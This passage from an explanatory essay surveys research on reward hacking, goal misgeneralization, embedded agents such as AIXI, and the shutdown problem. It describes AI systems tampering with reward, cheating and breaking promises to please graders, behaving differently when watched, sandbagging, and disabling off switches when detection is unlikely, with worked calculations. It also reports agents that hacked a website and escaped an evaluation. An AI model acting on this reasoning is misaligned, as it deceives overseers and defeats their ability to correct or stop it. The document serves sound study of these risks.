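They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy does better than the harmless baseline when the agent optimizes it only gently. Developers already limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing a model for drifting from its original policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* recommends penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches, not only changes in its action probabilities. Developers cannot determine from these results how much optimization is too much for a superintelligent agent, and too little would waste the agent's abilities.

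### The box and the camera

A perfect reward function might not be enough, according to an argument by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). An article in The Conversation gives a short version. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the reward doesn't misstate anyone's aim. The argument has six premises, each of which Cohen and colleagues consider likely to hold for a sufficiently advanced agent:

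1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment. It will consider both "my reward is the number on the box" and "my reward is the number the camera sees", since its experience so far fits both.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and runs an experiment when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
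4. Testing the hypotheses costs little according to either of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This includes gaining lasting control of what the camera sees.
6. The agent can probably beat weaker opponents, such as people, at any contest that it is possible to win.

The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward becomes 1 whatever the box displays, so it rejects the box hypothesis and plans to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. People might remove the paper, and asteroids or cosmic rays might damage the camera. More energy would always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent competes with people for energy.

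A numerical example shows how much the argument requires of premise 3. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6, the agent discounts by 0.99 per step, and preparing the paper takes one step without reward. Carrying on as before yields a total discounted reward of 60. If the camera hypothesis is true, the test leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a total of 99. If the box hypothesis is true, the test loses the agent 0.6. The agent should therefore run the test unless it is more than about 98.5% confident in the box hypothesis.

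The argument's final step, that the agent would fight over every joule, is weaker than the step to tampering. Once the camera is very safe, more energy makes it almost no safer, so even a small risk from a conflict with people could outweigh the benefit. An agent that faced no such risk would have no reason to stop taking energy.

### Reward as a tool for shaping the agent

Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent plans to maximize reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking in Markov decision processes, denied that training by reinforcement necessarily produces such agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward is a tool that changes the agent's network, and that the network need not contain any wish for it. Policy gradient training, a common method, adjusts the network's parameters θ after each attempt:

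change in θ = η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(actions taken)

Here η is the size of the step, R is the return, b is the usual return, used for comparison, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions just taken more likely. The training algorithm uses R after the agent has acted, and the agent never needs to observe R or have a concept of it. If an agent gets reward for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever made it pick up litter, which might be just a tendency to approach litter when it sees some.

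How strongly an action is reinforced also depends on how often the agent tries it. In the simplest case, the average push towards an action is proportional to its probability times its advantage over the average action. An action with a probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.03. Covering the camera might have an advantage of 0.4, but if the agent tries it once in a million attempts, the push is 75,000 times weaker, and if the agent never tries it, there is no push.

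This weakens premise 3. An agent that already cares about the world when it first understands the camera has no reason to want the paper there. It may even avoid the experiment, as someone might refuse heroin because they expect it to change what they want.

How well the reply works depends on how the agent learns. Some agents learn to predict reward and choose the actions they predict will bring the most. Such an agent can tamper without having practised it, as long as its model of the world correctly predicts that tampering brings more reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies directly to these agents, and also to an agent that keeps learning after release and can discover tampering at any time.

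Language models are a harder case. Developers train them with methods related to policy gradients, but the models have also been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and cheating. They can think of a hack and reason about whether it would increase their reward, so they need not discover it by chance. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which stumbled on hacks while exploring at random, with recent models that reason about their evaluation and then cheat in several steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Turner was right that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal, but these models have the knowledge and reasoning ability to make it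 one.

### Pursuing what went with reward

An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the classic demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one, they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in even 2% of the training levels noticeably reduced the problem.

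In another of their games, agents opened chests for reward and needed one key per chest. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could never use. They had learned to value the keys themselves, which were only a means of opening chests.

Rohin Shah and colleagues described a more worrying case in the same year. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner despite receiving negative rewards the whole time, which showed that its skills had carried over to the new setting better than its goal had.

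These were small agents in simple worlds. Later research has examined how training history shapes the goals agents learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines with one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment strongly influenced which goals the agents learned.

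The usual remedy is to train in situations where the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, as with the moved coin. This may not work against reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a reward-seeker will score highly in the new situations too if it correctly anticipates the grader, the automated process that scores its output.

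### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They wrote synthetic documents in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in the copies' behavior on the same task measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

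Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise:

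| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before either copy read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy in the 87% condition. This suggests it had been acting all along as if the grader rewarded only completion.

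Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use double quotes in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. This comparison matters because later checkpoints might simply have been better at absorbing documents of any kind. In a separate experiment, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

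This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards, but it doesn't show that the model wants approval as an end in itself. An agent that sought approval to avoid modification, and so protect some other goal, would behave the same way, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints were also not the product OpenAI released.

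In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The Olmo and o3 runs differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference explains the contrasting results.

An agent's goals can also depend on the setting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to grading or hacking, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such tests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The model acted more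 as if it had one set of goals for graded tasks and another for everything else than as if it had a single utility function that places a high value on reward.

### Which traits spread

A trait can spread in training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends on the action's quality. Each action also has a trait that doesn't affect the reward but may correlate with quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common during training, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

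The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this process. If z is an answer's trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

A second term covers changes in the trait, and is zero if the trait is fixed for each possible answer. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and the average reward is 0.8 for these answers and 0.6 for the others. If w is proportional to reward, the share of answers that involve such reasoning rises from 50% to about 57% in one round. This happens even if the reasoning doesn't contribute to the reward and only tends to occur alongside careful work.

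Teun van der Weij and colleagues also study why traits spread, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. More varied training could favour habits that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 training updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

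But the same arithmetic applies to any habit that is rewarded in every task, including reading instructions carefully and reporting results truthfully. Variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work, but graders' mistakes do, because only a reward-seeker gains from them. There is some evidence that good habits spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that adding a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of reward hacking.

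Selection also can't easily separate reward-seekers from schemers, which seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests one reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward, and training may remove that reasoning if it is never useful there. This is plausible, but it depends on how strongly training selects against a little unused reasoning in a large network, which nobody seems to have measured.

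### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training by human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made reward-seeking central to his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the published version, Christiano and Wiblin summarize the evidence as showing that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly. Christiano's main example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. Such systems might see people as the main obstacle and prefer them to be distracted or to rely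 on equipment the AI had already hacked.

This argument replaces the idealized planner in the box-and-camera argument with an agent trained by today's methods. It needs fewer assumptions about how agents learn, because people have already observed the cheating. It still has to explain why an agent that cheats on a test would try to overpower the people who run the test. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies developed AI as fast as they could, but he said any such number is a subjective opinion.

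Newer models cheat less on at least one measure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). So widespread cheating is not an inevitable result of training by reward. But a rate close to zero doesn't show whether a model dislikes cheating or avoids it because it expects a penalty.

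### What remains of "reward equals utility"

An agent that plans with a given reward function has that reward as its utility by construction, so the calculations about the off switch apply to it directly. The claim that a trained network's utility is its reward is a hypothesis about what the network learned. This hypothesis seems roughly right for late o3 checkpoints on graded tasks and wrong for the agents that ran past the coin. It may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong for a model that behaves differently when it detects a grader.

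The difference matters for control. In the one-off choice about the off switch, with a 20% chance of a press, leaving the switch alone was worth 8 and disabling it 9. If the agent itself objects to disabling the switch, and this lowers the value of disabling it by 5, the agent leaves the switch alone whether or not anyone would find out. If the agent cares only about reward, and its grader deducts 5 for detected tampering, disabling is worth 9 − 5d, where d is the probability of detection. This agent leaves the switch alone only if d is above 0.2. In training, where detection is likely, both agents leave the switch alone. A superintelligent agent that could hide its tampering or take over the grader would bring d close to zero, and then only the agent with its own objection would leave the switch alone.

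## Agents that are part of the world they act on

The agent in the switch example treats the switch, the operator and the grader as parts of the world it acts on, but does not include itself in that world. Its decision process has a state for "off" but none for "an engineer has changed how I decide", because the frameworks define a policy separately from the environment and assume that nothing in the environment can alter it. They usually also assume that the agent can carry out any calculation and that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. No real machine meets these assumptions. Assuming that the policy cannot be altered is a particular problem for a theory of control, because correcting an agent usually means changing how it decides.

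### AIXI, an agent without limits

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. It is what reinforcement learning turns into if the agent has unlimited computing power and starts out knowing nothing about its environment. There is no Markov assumption, so what happens next can depend on the whole history. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If its life lasts m steps, AIXI chooses

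aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each max is over the actions available at one step, and each Σ is over the percepts that could follow. The last factor is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

Each program p is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program has 1/1,024 the weight of a 10-bit one. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum any program that gets a past percept wrong. The bracket contains the reward still to come. AIXI works back from the last step, averaging over the possible percepts and picking the best action at each point, until it reaches the action to take now.

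An agent that predicts in this way will eventually predict accurately if its hypotheses include the true environment, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. This holds even if the environment never stabilizes or repeats itself. The agent's total prediction error over its lifetime is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for that environment.

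No computer can run AIXI. A computer can approximate ξ only from below. Its estimate rises towards the right value as it runs more programs for longer, but there is no way to compute how large the remaining error is. AIXI's choices are even harder to compute, because they depend on comparing such values, and a late increase in one of them could reverse the comparison.

### A player outside the game

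In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of its environment, and its computations obey the same laws of physics as everything else.

AIXI's formula maximises over its actions at every future step, so AIXI assumes that it will always choose whatever its present objective favours. If an engineer replaces that objective tomorrow, the assumption is false. The programs AIXI uses to model its environment cannot express such a change directly, because they describe only how percepts depend on actions.

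AIXI might still resist being switched off. A program can represent shutdown as rewards that stop, and reprogramming as buttons that no longer do anything. If AIXI gave such a program enough weight, it would have the same reason to disable its switch as the agent in the running example. AIXI would lack only the true explanation, that its choices come from a particular computer in the room. A machine built to approximate AIXI might therefore guard its switch but dismantle its own processor for the metal, if nothing in its experience had connected the processor with its actions.

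### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI also loses its guarantee of accurate prediction in worlds that contain another AIXI. It considers only environments whose probabilities a computer could approximate from below. A computer can't approximate AIXI's own choices this way, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to its actual environment. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if the players of a repeated game start with a grain of truth about each other and always respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up close to an equilibrium. But the condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each consider every program an opponent could run in a million steps per move. If finding the best reply to all of these takes more than a million steps, neither player's actual program is on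 the other's list. Raising the limit to a billion steps also makes the best reply harder to find.

The players could add the missing programs to their lists of hypotheses by hand, but Meulemans and colleagues show that this leads to a loop. Once player 2 takes player 1's program into account, player 2's best reply may change, and the new reply may be missing from player 1's list. The problem affects the players unequally when one is much more capable. A superintelligent agent might have good models of its overseers among its hypotheses, while the overseers have no hypothesis that resembles what it will do.

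To escape the loop, the lists must already contain the best replies to themselves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute constructed such lists using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even if those programs can consult the same device. The oracle answers at random when a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction, as when a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then outputs the opposite. Each output then has a probability of one half, so neither answer is wrong.

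A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can model worlds containing other agents of its own kind. An ordinary program can compute some reflective oracles by repeatedly revising its answers and eventually settling on the right ones, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but note that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

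### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI still has no place for itself in its picture of the world. Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace hypotheses about the environment with hypotheses about a whole universe, which includes the agent. For a history h, a universe λ specifies the probability λ(a | h) that the agent takes action a, as well as the probability λ(e | h, a) that percept e follows. After acting, the agent updates its beliefs on what it did:

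new weight of λ = old weight × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ(a | h) is the probability the agent assigned to its own action, averaged over all universes. The agent updates on the percept in the same way, so it can learn about the world from its own behaviour as well as from what it sees.

An agent's belief that another agent may be its copy can affect how it chooses. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 0. One agent assigns probability p to a universe where the other is a copy that will make the same move, and otherwise thinks the other is equally likely to make either move. Its expected payoff is 3p + 1.5(1 − p) from cooperating and p + 2.5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 1/3.

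In classical game theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy of itself, since its choice doesn't cause the copy's. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead follow evidential decision theory. They treat their own choice as evidence about what the other player will do, and pick the action that leads them to expect the best outcome. Philosophers dispute whether this is rational. One reason Meulemans and colleagues give for using the theory is that today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities, which is all that evidential reasoning needs. So even if it is the wrong theory of rationality, it plausibly describes agents people might build.

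Such agents will tend to believe that copies of themselves exist if they favour short programs. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing one agent and adding "twice" takes little more than 1,000.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that if their agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. They also proved that there is a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. These results describe what idealized agents would settle into and do not guarantee a good outcome for anyone outside the game.

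Meulemans and colleagues also require an agent that predicts its own actions to give every action a nonzero probability. The agent calculates the probability of a percept after an action by dividing the joint probability of the action and the percept by the probability of the action. If it were certain that it would never disable its switch, it would be dividing 0 by 0, and it couldn't work out what disabling the switch would lead to.

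Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct way to put AIXI inside its own world, by applying its preference for short programs to actions and percepts together. This can fail even in a world where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, which no program could produce, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match its action. Rescaling the agent's predicted probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for worlds without randomness. The failure may never arise in practice, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

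### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Some of the programs on AIXI's list stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.5, the usual interpretation is that the agent has a 50% chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes another interpretation, in which the hypothesis leaves open what happens next.

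The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 at each step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before it pays. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If missing probability means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow:

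| Meaning of the missing probability | Always play safe | Always take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

Every step in this world gives a reward of at least 1, so even the worst continuation is as good as playing safe, and the pessimist takes the risk. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would be 0 forever, and the pessimist would value an unknown future the same as death.

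Wyeth and Hutter also allow AIXI to have utility functions other than a sum of rewards. If the designer counts missing probability as death, the utility function must assign a value to a history ending at each point, so the designer can set the agent's attitude to ending. But some utility functions leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases with a continuity condition, which roughly requires that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility.

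They are cautious about both interpretations. They know of no strong argument that missing probability usually reflects a chance of death, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

### Limited computation

An agent is boundedly rational if it decides as well as it can with limited information and computing power. The economist Wim Naudé gives a formula for such agents in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022). The agent starts with a habit p₀, which gives each option a probability, and shifts to new probabilities p that maximize

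(1 − β) × expected utility − β × D(p ‖ p₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from its habit, and β is the weight the agent puts on the penalty for thinking.

In the one-off choice with a 20% risk of a press, disabling the switch is worth 1 more than leaving it alone. Suppose the agent's habit is to leave the switch alone 99% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds of disabling by e^((1 − β)/β), so the agent disables the switch 2.7% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 99% of the time at β = 0.1. A good habit protects the operator while thinking takes the agent a lot of effort, but a superintelligent agent would presumably think with little effort. Doubling all the utilities would also make this agent readier to abandon its habit, though it wouldn't affect an ideal maximizer.

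A bounded agent also has to guess the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Levine describes one approach, logical induction, which gives mathematical statements prices, like stocks, while a slow process proves theorems. The prices must not let any trader with a reasonably fast program and limited risk make unlimited profits. This is similar to requiring that an agent avoid money pumps, but it protects only against exploiters who also have limited computing power.

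### Small worlds and large worlds

Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to subjective probabilities in 1954, thought the theory suited only what he called small worlds. The economist Ken Binmore, quoted by Naudé, defines these using two proverbs from Savage. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross before you come to them. Scientific research is a large world, while a roulette table is a small one because a player can list every outcome in advance.

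Naudé used this distinction to argue that AI posed little threat of misalignment. According to Naudé, AI systems are built on expected utility theory, which works only in small worlds, so they are confined to small worlds, where they can do little harm beyond ordinary safety problems.

This is a mistake, because a machine can use a method even where the method is unreliable. Someone who manages a pension fund with formulas from the roulette table is still acting in a large world, and could lose a lot of money. The AI systems of 2022 stayed in small worlds because they were narrow, and Naudé accepts that alignment would become a problem if AI outgrew this limit. AI has now largely outgrown it. According to Levine, by May 2026 AI agents succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. In the Hugging Face incident that July, hundreds of agents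 adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had given them. They got out of an evaluation, which is about as small a world as developers can make.

A small-world model can make an agent more dangerous in a large world. Levine gives the example of a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's goal is fine, and a more careful maximizer would make the same delivery if its list of possibilities didn't include a mistake in the map.

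### Studying the agent, and learning without an end

Reinforcement learning has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Abel and colleagues call this focus on environments the first of the field's three dogmas. A learning algorithm describes only one kind of agent. Without a general model, researchers struggle to say where an agent ends and its environment begins, or how its body and limited resources affect what it does.

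The remaining dogma that Abel and colleagues criticize is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, as when a program plays backgammon until it has mastered the game. They would rather treat learning as adaptation that never has to end. Developers who test a model only once, before release, rely on the older view of learning. If the agent keeps learning after release, the test results describe a policy it may no longer follow.

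There may be no permanent solution for an agent to learn if its environment contains other learners. Meulemans and colleagues point out that training usually reinforces what worked in the past, which is a poor guide to what will work when other agents are changing too. An overseer is one of these other agents if they improve a monitor each time the agent gets past it.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

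Abel and colleagues hoped for general laws about agents, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They consider a finite world that the agent can observe fully, with fixed transition probabilities and some route from every state to every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P in its world, with an error of at most

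√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that an agent can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. An observer tells the robot to push the door 20 times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must signal its choice with its first move. An optimal robot chooses "more than k" for k up to 5 and "at most k" for k of 6 or more. From these choices, the observer can infer that the door opens on roughly 25% to 30% of pushes, without seeing any pushes.

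For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. This bound shrinks as one over the square root of the depth, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can cope with deep enough goals. But Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

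This theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment, unlike the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which concerned agents that perform well when an experimenter alters their environment. The model it recovers is of the actual environment, whereas Savage's theorem fits beliefs to an agent's choices whether or not those beliefs are true.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth.

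*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see everything. δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two ways of achieving a goal, which would reveal nothing about its world model. The paper also shows that for agents that don't act at random, much simpler goals are enough, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n. The result for partly hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds, because after its first move the agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by wandering at random. It therefore only has to know which of the two ways of succeeding is more likely.

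An overseer can use this method without access to the agent's internals, because it needs only the agent's choices. People often can't model the domains where they most want AI's help. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from the agent and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The better the agent is at long tasks, the more accurate the model will be, so this oversight could improve as agents become more capable.

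The model would show what the agent's actions lead to, but not what the agent wants. An agent that sandbags, deliberately scoring below its ability, also no longer satisfies the theorem's assumption, and one that guessed the purpose of the questions could choose its answers to mislead. The model could also be inaccurate about rare events, which include many of the accidents an overseer worries about. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 101 could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself.

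The theorem also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and no other state can be reached from permanent shutdown. An overseer could meet this requirement by making shutdown reversible, but the agent's choices would then show only what it expects from a pause.

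## Preferences that would let an agent be shut down

An overseer who can't tell what an agent wants could still correct its mistakes if the agent let people stop it whatever it wanted. With some agents the question doesn't arise. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't prevent them, so only their wishes matter. If an agent understands its off switch and can reach it, its own preferences matter too. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design such an agent so that it

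1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Nate Soares and colleagues set a broader standard in 2015, in the paper that introduced the term "corrigible". As Thorstad lists their criteria, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley only requires an agent to leave the shutdown button alone, whereas a corrigible agent would also tend to repair the button if it broke. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the button to be pressed, since an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe might be right to ask people to stop it.

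### Thornley's theorem

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. Trying to prevent a press lowers this to f, and trying to cause one raises it to h. The choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

1. How the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
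2. It predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to compare its present actions.
3. It doesn't care about tampering as such. Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button are equally good to it.
4. If it is indifferent between two things, it doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between them.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
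6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button and P what it expects if somebody does. Leaving the button alone gives it gP + (1 − g)U, and trying to prevent a press gives it fP + (1 − f)U. By conditions 3, 4 and 5, U is equally good to the agent whichever action came before it, and so is P, so the two actions differ only in how likely they make each outcome. If the agent prefers U to P, then by condition 6 it prefers the action with the higher chance of U, so it tries to prevent the press. It does this even if it can only lower the risk from 20% to 19%, because the attempt has no downside for the agent here. If it prefers P, it tries to cause a press for the same reason.

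The theorem doesn't assume completeness, continuity or the full independence axiom, so even an agent that is far from being an expected utility maximizer can resist being shut down.

The agent could avoid the fight by having no preference between U and P, but Thornley's second theorem shows that this is hard for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and between two lives of the same length it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. If each life can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them.

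In practice, interfering with a button takes time and resources, but a patient agent will often do it anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it. Then it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. An impatient agent would give up less to prevent a shutdown, but it would also be less useful.

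Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the obvious response, which is to reject condition 3 and train the agent to dislike tampering. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, talk people out of pressing the real one, or make copies of itself that don't respond to it. The dislike might also be too weak. In the switch example, an agent with a penalty of 5 for disabling the switch tolerated a 60% risk of a press. If it found a way to earn ten times as much, it would tolerate only a 15% risk under the same penalty.

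### Is a request a reason to stop?

In Thornley's set-up, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad thinks that a request would change a lot. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An artificial agent might also care about doing what people ask, in which case condition 3 would fail once they asked it to stop. People also seldom stop a useful machine for no reason, so a request should make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end in catastrophe.

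The evidence helps only if the agent wants to avoid the catastrophe. Suppose a shutdown request raises the agent's estimate of the risk from almost zero to 30%, and the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss of L. Disabling the switch is then worth 9 − 0.3L, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent prefers to shut down if L is above 30, which is three times the value it could get from running forever. An agent that cared about people as most of us do would put L far above 30.

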